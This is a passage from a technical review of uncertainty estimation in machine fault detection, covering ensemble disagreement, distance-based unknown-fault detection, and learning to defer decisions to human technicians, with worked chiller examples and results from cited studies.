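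Now suppose air gets into the refrigerant and raises the pressure to p = 4, with t still at 0. The members' values of z are −7, −3 and 1, and their scores are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.73. The average is 0.26, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is "normal". But the members disagree widely, so the machine goes near the top of a list ranked by disagreement.

This warning depends on b having kept its random value. Many developers use weight decay, which pushes a weight towards zero unless it reduces the training error. With weight decay, b is close to 0 in every member, and all three score the faulty chiller at about 0.05. Decision trees have the same weakness because a tree splits on a measurement only where the split helps to separate the training cases. No tree would use the pressure, however many trees the ensemble had. The average is then low and the spread is close to zero, so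 no technician visits the machine.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same limitation, noting that a measurement with little influence during training can drift a long way without raising the ensemble's uncertainty. They add that members are never fully independent, because they learn from the same dataset. Bagging gives each member a different sample of that dataset, but it can't supply a fault type that the dataset lacks. Members of a deep ensemble all train on the same cases, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that their disagreement comes only from randomness in the training procedure. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. The developer therefore has to test whether disagreement rises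 on unfamiliar inputs.

The difficulty goes beyond ensembles. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell the known classes apart, which may be useless for recognising a new one. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance check on those features scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that ensembles do not solve this problem either.

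Experiments have given mixed results on whether disagreement rises when conditions change. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which used deep ensembles to forecast El Niño, disagreement grew as conditions moved further from the training data. At long forecast ranges, the individual networks did not become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and some became more confident, so disagreement gave a warning that the networks' own confidence did not. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) also found a sharp rise in disagreement under changed conditions, using a tabular dataset, the usual format for chiller readings. The rise was largest for the deep ensemble.

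Graph neural networks handle linked data, such as readings from sensors along a road network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. The networks kept agreeing when conditions changed and their errors grew.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured a case in which disagreement fell as prediction error rose. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three networks predict what its camera will show one step later. Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs of identical trials and changed something midway through one trial of each pair. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual size. With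 a cut-off that gave 5% false alarms, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery trials. A change of lighting, which doesn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced this to the networks using the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction shows. The ensemble was small, and its members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the fully trained original didn't use the block's response either. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more diverse ensemble would help.

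A possible remedy is to train the members to disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for satellite and aerial images by blurring some of the training pictures and encouraging the members to give different answers for them. The blurred pictures don't have to resemble the unfamiliar images the system will receive later. For a chiller, the equivalent might be to shift one measurement at a time by an implausible amount. This would at least keep the members from all ignoring the pressure.

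### The held-out-fault study of 2020

Tan and colleagues tested the inspection scheme on unseen machine faults in August 2020. They used six fault types from the RP-1043 chiller and 25 from air-handling units, which another ASHRAE project had recorded in spring, summer and winter. They also used a benchmark power system with high-impedance faults, in which current escapes through a poor conductor, such as dry ground under a fallen line. They grouped the power faults separately by location (three groups), impedance (six) and type (four), where the type depends on which wires touch each other or the ground.

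The researchers removed each of the 44 groups in turn from the training data, trained a detector on the other groups in the same dataset, and measured how many of the removed faults it missed.

They also changed the way developers choose a detector's settings, such as the depth of a tree. The usual method, k-fold cross-validation, divides the training data at random into k parts and tests each candidate on one part after training it on the rest. Every fault type then appears on both sides of the split, so the method rewards settings that work well on familiar faults. Tan and colleagues instead rehearse the arrival of an unseen fault:

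1. Withhold one of the fault types available for training.
2. Train a model with each candidate setting on most of the remaining data.
3. Test the models on the withheld type, and also on some held-back cases of the familiar types.
4. Repeat with each fault type withheld in turn, and keep the settings that do best.
5. Average the models from these rehearsals, instead of training a new model on all the data.

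If the final test is on refrigerant leaks, for example, five other chiller faults are available. The method runs five rehearsals, and each model trains on four of the five faults.

Most of the removed groups were easy to detect, with almost no misses, probably because each resembled a fault that remained in the training data. Only eight of the 44 were hard: refrigerant leaks and condenser fouling on the chiller, one air-handling fault from each season, and one location, one impedance and one type of power fault. The rehearsal method missed fewer faults in these eight groups than k-fold cross-validation or a single random split did. Averaging the rehearsal models also worked better than retraining on all the training data, even though each averaged model had trained on one fewer fault type.

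The researchers then compared the two ways of drawing up the inspection list, using ensembles of five or ten trees or networks. Both lists reduced the number of missed faults, and the list based on disagreement left fewer than the list based on the average score. This is the main evidence for using disagreement to find missed faults in machines, but it is limited. The results appear only as graphs, cover only the hard groups and assume an expert who corrects every missed fault on the list. One sentence in the paper also describes choosing settings by their test scores. If that is what happened, the reported miss rates are too low, though the method description refers to validation scores.

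### Why disagreement may do better on unseen faults

Tan and colleagues left the reason for future work. The theorem that favours the average score assumes that the spread depends only on the average, and a likely explanation is that unseen faults break this assumption. This is an inference, not one of their findings. The assumption is plausible for a known fault that gradually worsens, because the members' scores rise together. An unseen fault may affect only the measurements that one or two members rely on. Those members give it a high score and the others a score near zero, as in case B earlier, where one member of five output 0.90. The average stays low, so the average score ranks the machine below healthy ones to which all the members give slightly raised scores, while disagreement ranks it above them.

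The way Tan and colleagues built their ensembles may also have helped. They averaged rehearsal models trained on different sets of fault types, which adds another source of disagreement about a new fault type. Ordinary bagging leaves every common fault type in every member's training data.

However, a varying spread is not enough by itself to make disagreement the better measure. Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations included "shifted" cases, in which the members' individual errors were scattered up to six times as widely as in ordinary cases. The assumption fails there too, yet disagreement still did worse than the entropy of the average in every setting. The gap was smallest with three members and the widest scatter.

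The simulation leaves out unseen faults that only some members can detect. Its shifted cases give the members the same underlying signal as the ordinary cases, with more noise, and averaging removes much of that noise. If only one of five members uses the affected measurement, averaging instead dilutes the one useful signal. Disagreement should have its largest advantage when most members, but not all, miss the fault. An operator could check this for a particular machine by extending the rehearsal method to withhold each known fault type in turn and count how many of the missed faults each list finds.

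### Bearings at an unfamiliar speed

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues tested classifiers on known bearing faults at a speed absent from the training data. They used vibration recordings from Jiangnan University in China of healthy bearings and bearings with three kinds of damage, running at 600, 800 and 1,000 revolutions per minute. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression on recordings from the two lower speeds, then tested the average of the three models' predictions on 5,859 short segments recorded at 1,000 revolutions per minute.

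The ensemble classified 40.64% of the segments correctly. Always answering "normal" would have been right 50.03% of the time, because half the segments came from healthy bearings. The ensemble's result was still the best of the three possible tests. Its accuracy was 27.10% when the held-out speed was 800 revolutions and 24.66% when it was 600. An earlier version of the software had reached 82.6% when the researchers mixed all the speeds and split the segments at random. The gap shows how misleading a random split can be, although the earlier version also differed in other ways and overlapping segments could fall on both sides of its split.

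The segment length may be part of the problem. Each segment lasts about 20 milliseconds, or between a fifth and a third of a shaft turn at these speeds. It may therefore miss the jolt when a damaged spot passes under load, and the fraction of a turn it covers changes with the speed. The researchers did not test longer segments.

The ensemble recognised only 21% of the healthy segments and called the rest faulty, but it missed about 5% of the faulty ones. Only about 45% of the alarms were false, because half of the test segments were faulty. In a factory where 2% of bearings were damaged, the same rates would make almost 98% of the alarms false. Technicians would have no time for a second list of machines to inspect, so an operator would have to reduce the false alarms before adding one.

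#### The risk-coverage curve

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues compared uncertainty scores using the risk-coverage curve. The curve assumes that the software accepts its verdicts in order, starting with the least uncertain, and passes the rest to somebody else. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. With a useful score, risk stays low until coverage is high.

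If five verdicts, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the risk after each one is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The average of these, 0.20, is the area under the curve, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and score 0.13. A random order would score 0.40 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

| Score used for ranking | Area under the curve | Accuracy on the least uncertain half |
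|---|---|---|
| Vote disagreement | 0.445 | 52.1% |
| Gap between the two most probable classes | 0.422 | 50.3% |
| Probability of the most probable class | 0.405 | 53.4% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.392 | 55.8% |
| Logistic regression alone, by its own confidence | 0.377 | 57.5% |

Vote disagreement scored worst, and the confidence of a single logistic regression (last row) scored better than anything computed from the ensemble. But the ensemble was wrong on 59.4% of the segments and logistic regression on 42.1%, so a random order would score 0.594 for the ensemble and 0.421 for logistic regression. With an error rate r and many cases, a perfect ranking scores r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which gives 0.228 for the ensemble and 0.105 for logistic regression. Entropy therefore achieved about 55% of the possible improvement over a random order, vote disagreement about 41%, and the confidence of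 logistic regression only 14%.

Logistic regression had the lowest area because it made fewer errors, but its confidence scores did not help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. It was 57.5% accurate on the half of the segments with the highest confidence and 57.9% accurate on all of them. An operator who expects new speeds should first choose the most accurate model, but could still need a better way to find its mistakes.

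Entropy was mainly useful for identifying verdicts that were likely to be correct. When the researchers sorted the segments into ten equal groups by entropy, the error rate rose from 15.5% in the lowest group to 84.5% in the fifth, and was between 71% and 78% in the five highest. A technician who started with the highest-entropy segments would have found no more errors than one who started with those in the middle of the ranking.

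In the half of the verdicts with the lowest entropy, which seemed safe, 63.7% were wrong where the members disagreed and 28.2% where they agreed. But a rule that used both entropy and votes improved the area by less than 0.0001, even though the researchers chose the best such rule after seeing the errors. Within that half, the members probably disagree more often where entropy is higher, so entropy already puts most of those segments in a similar order.

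The votes also indicate how often the members make the same mistake. All three agreed with the ensemble's verdict on 1,655 segments, and 28.7% of those verdicts, about 475, were wrong. A list ranked by disagreement would put these errors last.

All these figures count every kind of error. The published rates imply that about two thirds of the errors were false alarms, most of the rest confused one kind of damage with another, and only about 4% were missed faults. The study is good evidence that an unfamiliar speed can severely reduce an ensemble's accuracy, but it provides much less evidence about how well each score would find the missed faults among "normal" verdicts.

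Training on many more machines has not removed the problem. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a large model tested on ten datasets from different machines. For each test, the researchers trained the model on the other nine datasets. It identified the condition correctly less than half the time on every dataset but one, where accuracy was 63%. It was better at the simpler task of telling faulty machines from normal ones, which decides whether a technician should visit. Accuracy on that task was generally between 60% and 90%.

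#### Comparing two descriptions of the same signal

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues got a better result by giving two models different features of the vibration signal. One logistic regression used twelve statistics of the signal over time, such as its average strength and how sharply it peaks. The other used eleven frequency features, such as where most of the energy lies. They measured how far apart the two models' probabilities were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and ranked the first model's predictions by that distance.

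The area under the curve was 0.287, compared with 0.365 for the first model's own entropy. When both models were trained only at 600 revolutions and tested at 1,000, the figures were 0.542 and 0.734. The researchers also tested the models on recordings from a different machine, at Case Western Reserve University. The two models agreed on 52.6% of the original test segments but only 2.9% of the new ones. Entropy scores were lower on the new recordings, so ranking machines by entropy would have made the unfamiliar machine appear safer than a familiar one.

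This fits the explanation of shared blind spots, since two models that use different information are less likely to ignore the same change. But part of the gain arose because the frequency model was more accurate, so a large distance between the two often meant that the first model was wrong and the second right. Another score that used the frequency model more directly reached 0.203. The researchers describe these tests as newer and less closely checked than the rest of their study. For a chiller, one could try the same idea by giving some members only the refrigerant pressures and others only the water temperatures and flows.

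### Checking how far a case lies from the training data

Soon after the Berkeley work, engineers were using ensembles to warn of unknown machine faults. *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis* (Han and Li, 2022) describes a system that issues a warning when a deep ensemble's uncertainty passes a threshold. *An uncertainty-informed framework for trustworthy fault diagnosis in safety-critical applications* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bayesian network whose predictions are referred to a human expert when their risk exceeds a set limit.

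In Jalayer and colleagues' comparison, deep ensembles recognised unfamiliar bearing recordings better than dropout or a Bayesian network did, at both thresholds tested. But the comparison used only recordings from Case Western Reserve University, which are unusually easy to classify. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues' ensemble made no errors on them in three of four tests with an unfamiliar load.

A more direct approach measures how far a new case lies from the training data. In *MouldIt*, Ayad (2026) compared the two approaches on injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. He generated up to 16,000 pressure curves, covering five kinds of fault, from one real recording and withheld each kind in turn. One detector, a random forest of 200 trees, flagged a part as unknown when its confidence was low. The other used principal component analysis (PCA) to summarise each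 curve in 32 numbers. It flagged curves that lay far from every known class or that could not be reconstructed accurately from those numbers.

With both cut-offs set to flag 5% of the familiar parts, the forest's confidence flagged 30.1% of the unknown faults and the distance check flagged 73.5%. The forest classified some of the others as the wrong fault, which is enough to stop a bad part. But it passed 27.3% of the unknown faults as good parts, compared with 0.0% of the known ones. When Ayad kept the forest's classifications and replaced its confidence flag with the distance check, only 5.5% of the unknown faults passed as good. Rejections of good parts also fell, from 5.3% to 3.2%, so the improvement did not come from simply rejecting more parts.

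Ayad did not test disagreement between the trees. But fully grown trees mostly vote for a single class with full confidence, so disagreement would probably have ranked the parts much as the forest's confidence did. The data are synthetic, and real faults may differ from good parts in less convenient ways. Even so, the forest missed more than a quarter of unknown faults while catching nearly every known one, and a test on known faults alone would not have revealed this.

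Other methods also use distance from the known classes to flag unknown faults. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) sets a range of three standard deviations around each known class in ultrasonic welding and flags any weld outside all the ranges. With a damaged tool as the unknown fault, it flagged every unknown case and classified 94% of the known ones correctly. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) applies two tests to bearings under new operating conditions. It flags a case that is too far from the nearest known class, or almost as close to the second-nearest class as to the nearest. The second test can catch combined damage, such as faults in both the inner and outer rings, which may lie between the two known faults.

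A large distance from the training data doesn't always indicate a fault. A chiller in a record heat wave lies far from its training data even if nothing is wrong with it. The developer also has to choose which measurements count towards the distance, without knowing which ones the next unseen fault will change. In Li and colleagues' image tests, using only the most relevant features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but the relevant features were different for each kind of new image.

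Mohammadi and colleagues compared disagreement within an ensemble to a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training inputs. The boundary method had lower overall error on a simulated pair of water tanks and on a truck's exhaust-cleaning system, but the ensemble did better on a car engine. They note that the boundary covers every measurement, including those that had no influence on the ensemble, but becomes less reliable as the number of measurements grows. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, there is a case for using both.

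### Withholding an alarm or sending a technician

Mohammadi and colleagues used the ensemble to reduce false alarms, so their software treats unfamiliar cases in the opposite way to the inspection scheme. When the members disagree more than a set limit, it marks the case "out of range" and raises no alarm, even if the sensor reading is far from the ensemble's prediction. Otherwise it reports a fault if the gap between the two exceeds a threshold that widens when the data are noisy. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation. The table gives the false-alarm rate and then the missed-detection rate, averaged over the software's individual tests. (Each test should respond to certain faults and ignore others, so a false alarm here includes a response to the wrong fault.)

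| System | Fixed threshold | Threshold adapted to noise | Adapted threshold, unfamiliar cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks | 14.1%, 21.1% | 9.1%, 23.0% | 2.2%, 43.8% |
| Truck exhaust cleaning | 13.8%, 51.1% | 4.7%, 64.0% | 4.0%, 72.9% |
| Car engine | 4.8%, 54.3% | 0.7%, 58.0% | 0.4%, 67.3% |

Adapting the threshold to noise removed many false alarms, and it lost few detections on the water tanks. Withholding alarms for unfamiliar cases then raised the tanks' missed-detection rate from 23.0% to 43.8%. The entire increase came from correct alarms that the software suppressed because the classifiers disagreed. The researchers explain that a change in operating conditions and a real fault can both look unfamiliar, so the rule discards both.

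On the truck and the engine, withholding alarms when the classifiers disagreed removed less than one percentage point of false alarms but about nine points of correct ones, so it was a poor use of the disagreement. An operator who instead sent a technician to the "out of range" cases would recover those correct alarms, but the technician would also visit healthy machines in unusual conditions. The study doesn't report how many cases the software marked "out of range".

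Comparing a prediction with the reading that follows can also reveal errors that the members share. When the floor became slippery in Khan and Šiljak's robot experiment, the gap between the predicted and actual camera features rose to 2.08 times its usual size, even as disagreement fell. The robot gets this warning only after it has moved, which may be too late. For a chiller with a slow leak, a warning a few minutes after the reading still leaves time to arrange a visit.

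## When the technician is the better judge

When an inspection list is based on uncertainty, technicians receive the cases for which the classifiers' predictions are uncertain. This helps only if the technician is more likely than the software to be right, and a case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for a person. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, addresses this by estimating how likely the model and the person each are to judge a case correctly. The system defers the case (hands the decision to the person) only when the person is more likely to be right.

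### Comparing the technician with the model

Let m be the model's chance of being right about a particular case, t the technician's chance on the same case, and c the cost of asking the technician, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer if

t − c > m

Suppose a chiller has raised an alarm, and the model assigns a 70% probability to the cause being a refrigerant leak rather than a fouled condenser. Technicians who examine chillers with these symptoms name the right fault 60% of the time. Over 100 such chillers, the model's diagnoses would lead to 30 wrong repairs and the technicians' to 40. Deferring to the technicians would therefore add ten wrong repairs and take up their time. A system that deferred every diagnosis with less than 80% confidence would make this mistake.

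The opposite mistake is also possible. The model may be 90% sure about a valve that a technician can judge correctly at a glance 99% of the time. Asking the technician is then worthwhile if it costs less than 9% of what an error costs, but a list ranked by uncertainty would put this valve well below the first case.

The rule in this form treats all errors alike, which is reasonable for choosing between two repairs but not for deciding whether a machine is healthy. Suppose the model calls 100 machines normal with 70% confidence, and 30 of them are faulty. A technician who is right 60% of the time, on faulty and healthy machines alike, finds 18 of the 30 faults and wrongly calls 28 of the 70 healthy machines faulty. Total errors rise from 30 to 40, but missed faults fall from 30 to 12. At the earlier prices of 200 for a visit and 20,000 for a missed fault, the visits cost 20,000 and save 360,000,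 so they are worth making unless each unnecessary repair costs more than about 12,000. A technician who is less accurate than the model can therefore still be worth sending, and where faults could be missed, the operator should compare expected costs, as in the cost rule for inspections.

### Training a model to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as an extension of rejection, the older approach behind Chow's rule. In its example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

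Rejection charges the model a fixed price for every case it passes on. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed price with the person's actual loss on that case, so that training minimises

model's loss on the cases it keeps + person's loss on the cases it defers

They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. So if technicians are equally reliable on every kind of machine and fault, routing by the model's uncertainty works as well as learning to defer, provided the cut-off is right. The Berkeley group's perfect technician meets this condition. Learning to defer can improve on uncertainty only where the technician's reliability varies from case to case.

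Their model could also defer to a person who had information the model lacked, as a technician beside the machine would. They simulated the people in their experiments because real decision data were hard to obtain. One simulated person was accurate, one was strongly biased, and one was unreliable about certain groups.

Training such a system is awkward because the number of errors changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found the first smooth substitute with a guarantee that minimising it leads to the best deferral decisions, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The network has one output q for each class and one more for "defer", and the outputs add up to 1. In the version that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give in *Learning to Defer under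 Expert Drift*, training minimises the average of

−log q(true class) − e × log q(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert was right about that training case and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore rewards deferral only on cases like those the expert got right. Butt and colleagues' network also had an extra output for abstaining, but its reward didn't depend on who took over.

At the minimum of the loss, the outputs are proportional to the class probabilities and the technician's chance of being right. For the chiller with the suspected leak, these are 0.7 for a leak, 0.3 for fouling and 0.6 for the technician, which add up to 1.6. The outputs are therefore 7/16, 3/16 and 6/16. The output for a leak is the largest, so the system does not refer the case to the technician, as the rule requires when asking is free.

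The cost assigned to asking a person can sharply change how many cases the model handles itself. In one experiment in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the model kept about 30% of the cases at a cost setting of 0.05 and about 83% at 0.15. At settings below 0.05, it passed nearly every case to the person. An operator who slightly underestimates the cost of a visit could send technicians far more work than they can do.

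### Too few records of technicians' decisions

Each training example needs the machine's readings, its true condition and the technician's verdict, but maintenance records seldom contain all three. If technicians inspect only the machines that trigger an alarm, they give no verdicts on machines classified as normal. Even for alarms, the technician's verdict is often the only evidence of the true condition. If a technician overlooks a small leak and closes the job as "no fault found", the record looks the same as a correct verdict on a healthy machine. To measure how often this happens, the operator would need a second, more thorough inspection of some of the same machines.

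Operators also can't assume that experienced people know best. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 expert-written rules for chillers, air-handling units, boilers and other equipment. Most describe the readings that triggered a rule and ask which maintenance action fits. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The best language model scored 73.6% on the full benchmark. Leading models also correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that every practitioner got wrong, though the human test was small.

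The practitioners, however, had only the text and could not look at the machine. When the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, the best model still chose it 63% of the time. These results are a good reason to measure who is better at which task, but they don't show who is better at inspecting a machine.

One response to the shortage of records is to learn each expert's strengths from a small sample. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains a model on a few of each expert's past answers, alongside the correct ones. The model then predicts whether that expert would be right about each of the other training images, and the deferral system trains on these predictions in place of the missing records. For a new expert, the system needs only a small set of past decisions and no retraining.

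The researchers tested this on ten simulated experts. In the main test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each expert was always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two. With 100 labelled examples per expert, the system reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. They deliberately used a weak classifier, since a nearly perfect one would not need to defer to the experts.

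They also varied how many classes the experts knew. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the classifier alone.

| Classes the expert knows | Expert's own accuracy | Same deferral rule for all experts | Rule adapted to each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | −11.8 | −3.6 |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | −3.8 | +4.9 |
| 8 of 10 | about 80% | +9.3 | +12.7 |

The experts in the middle row were right only half the time, much less often than the classifier, but they still improved the result once the system had learned which classes each of them knew. Similarly, a technician with a poor overall record may be the best person to ask about compressors.

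With the weakest experts, even the adapted rule did worse than no deferral. A perfect rule could never do worse, because it could keep every case rather than defer, so the loss must come from wrong estimates of when the expert is right. An operator with few records should expect some of this loss. Real technicians are also less regular than these simulated experts, and the researchers warn that their method performs worse when an expert's first few examples are inconsistent, with the expert getting some cases right and similar ones wrong.

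### Availability, changing accuracy and fatigue

Even good records go out of date as technicians change shifts, gain experience and get tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns during use, while the available experts and their reliability change from one case to the next. For each case, the system chooses between its own verdict and the experts on duty, then gets feedback only on whether that choice was right. It occasionally chooses at random to keep learning about options it would otherwise avoid.

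They proved, under certain assumptions, that the total excess loss compared with the best fixed policy grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases, or about four times as many under a more favourable condition. Both rates are slow for a building with a few dozen visits a year.

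The method also requires the system to learn afterwards whether each decision it made itself was correct. In maintenance, this is impossible when the system labels a machine "normal" and nobody checks it.

#### Fatigue and workload limits

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. It first rises as the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

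accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − h)))

Here n is the number of cases so far, h is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. One of the paper's example curves covers a session of 100 cases, with h = 37.5 and k = 0.1. Accuracy climbs from 90% to 100% over the first five cases and then declines towards 70%. The formula gives 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60. If the model's confidence in a case is 80%, the person is the better judge up to about the 44th case, and the model is better after that.

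Every deferral tires the person for later cases, so comparing the two at each moment isn't enough. A good policy may have the system decide a fairly easy case itself so that the person is fresh for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues trained such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of long sequences of decisions. They also set lower and upper limits on the person's workload, with a penalty that increased whenever the system strayed outside them in training. With limits of 55% and 65% of cases, the model decided about 40% itself.

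The method was generally more accurate than four earlier ones on four image collections, whatever the workload. But all the people were simulated, and their accuracy followed the type of curve that the researchers had built into the training. The chance of a mistake also depended only on workload, so a tired person was no worse at hard images than at easy ones. A technician who visits a few chillers a day probably doesn't tire like somebody who classifies 100 images in a row, so an operator shouldn't use these curves. The workload limits are more useful, since they serve the same purpose as a review share and also guarantee technicians a minimum number of cases.

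#### Following a change in accuracy

Mou and colleagues' system uses the position of a case in the working session and, where known, whether the expert's recent answers were right, without assuming a particular curve. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases judged correctly fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

The main test is closer to real behaviour than most. It simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, then replayed each person's 200 actual answers.

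| Annotator | Accuracy with a fixed deferral rule | Accuracy with the adaptive rule | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | +3.8 points |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | +1.8 points |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | +0.8 points |

The first two columns of results come from the simulations. The gains were similar with real answers, although the third gain is too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers. The researchers also ran tests on chest X-rays and hate speech, using simulated experts. For the X-rays, they exaggerated the change in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

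Most of the benefit came from accounting for how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 percentage points. If technicians' accuracy follows a regular pattern, an operator might therefore get most of the benefit by simply adjusting for the time of day. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. However, a system that has stopped deferring to someone gets no such feedback, so it can't detect when that person's accuracy recovers.

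#### Choosing what to tell the technician

A technician's accuracy also depends on the information they have. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the deferral decision to include which extra information to buy for the expert. The best policy first finds the cheapest option for each expert, which may be to buy nothing, and then compares the experts.

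In an invented example, a wrong diagnosis costs 1,000, a senior technician's visit costs 200, a junior technician's visit costs 100, and a detailed pressure recording costs 50.

| Technician | Chance of error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, no recording | 20% | 400 |
| Senior, with recording | 18% | 430 |
| Junior, no recording | 40% | 500 |
| Junior, with recording | 15% | 300 |

The recording is a waste of money for the senior technician, who would do nearly as well without it, but it makes the junior technician the cheapest choice. A system that chose the better unaided technician before considering the recording would miss this option. The training method assumes experts whose answers stay fixed and who can judge the same case with and without each source of information. These conditions are easy to meet with computer models but much harder to meet with technicians, who can't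 forget what they have just read.

### Sorting aircraft maintenance records

Work on aircraft maintenance records shows why the person's accuracy on the deferred cases matters. In *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance Records with Machine Learning*, Iyer, Virani and colleagues (2022) wanted to automate assigning each written record to a part of the aircraft, such as the landing gear. A fleet of 300 aircraft can produce over 1,000 records a day. They used about 55,000 records from the eight most common categories, which cover 40% of their collection.

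A small language model proposes a category for a new record. The system then finds the training records that most resemble it in the model's internal representations. If these neighbours all belong to the proposed category, the system accepts the category automatically. Otherwise, the record goes to a person, who can see the neighbours' categories as suggestions. Requiring ten neighbours to agree instead of three makes the automatic decisions more accurate but leaves more records for people.

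| | Basic model | Model further trained on maintenance records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all records | 80% | 94% |
| Share accepted automatically | 51% | 83% |
| Accuracy on accepted records | 97% | 98% |

Iyer and colleagues calculate that if people are right 90% of the time, the basic model and a person would together reach almost 94% accuracy. They did not test any people on the deferred records. The 90% is an estimate of the accuracy of manual sorting in general, but the deferred records are harder for the model and may be harder for people too.

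The table gives a rough estimate of how accurate people must be for deferral to help. The better model's overall accuracy of 94% implies that it was right on about 75% of the records it deferred. If people are right on 90% of those records, the joint accuracy is nearly 97%, but if they are right on only 70%, it falls to about 93%, slightly below the model alone. With the basic model, people need to be right on only about 62% of the deferred records to match it, so deferral is much safer. Improving the model therefore raises the accuracy people need on the cases it still defers.

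The accuracy figures depend on human judgement, because the "correct" category is the one somebody assigned. If people are right only 90% of the time, a model that agrees with them 98% of the time may do so partly because it has learned their habitual mistakes.

### Language models above diagnostic tools

Another possible arrangement is to have a language model read the sensor data, the fault-detection software's diagnosis and the maintenance history before giving the final verdict. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether such a model uses a specialised tool's diagnosis well. No technicians took part, but the model's task was much like a deferral system's, because it had to decide case by case which of two imperfect judgements to trust.

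The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. The runs covered normal operation and five kinds of fault. Seven language models diagnosed each run from a summary of the readings, then again with one added sentence giving the prediction of the tool, an ordinary logistic regression. On average, the language models were right 64.67% of the time alone and 77.43% with the tool's prediction. The tool alone was right 83.33% of the time, so an operator would have done better to use it without the language models.

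Perfect choices between the two original answers would have reached 92.76%. Kim's counts show where the combination fell short.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 |
| Only the tool | 295 | 155 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 |

The language models rejected nearly half of the tool's useful corrections, but rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 useful corrections, but it also gave up its answer in nine of the 12 cases where only it was right. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its answer in all 15 such cases and rejected all 15 useful corrections. It was already as accurate as the tool, so ignoring the tool was no worse than always following it. Choosing correctly between the two answers each time would have raised its accuracy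 by ten percentage points.

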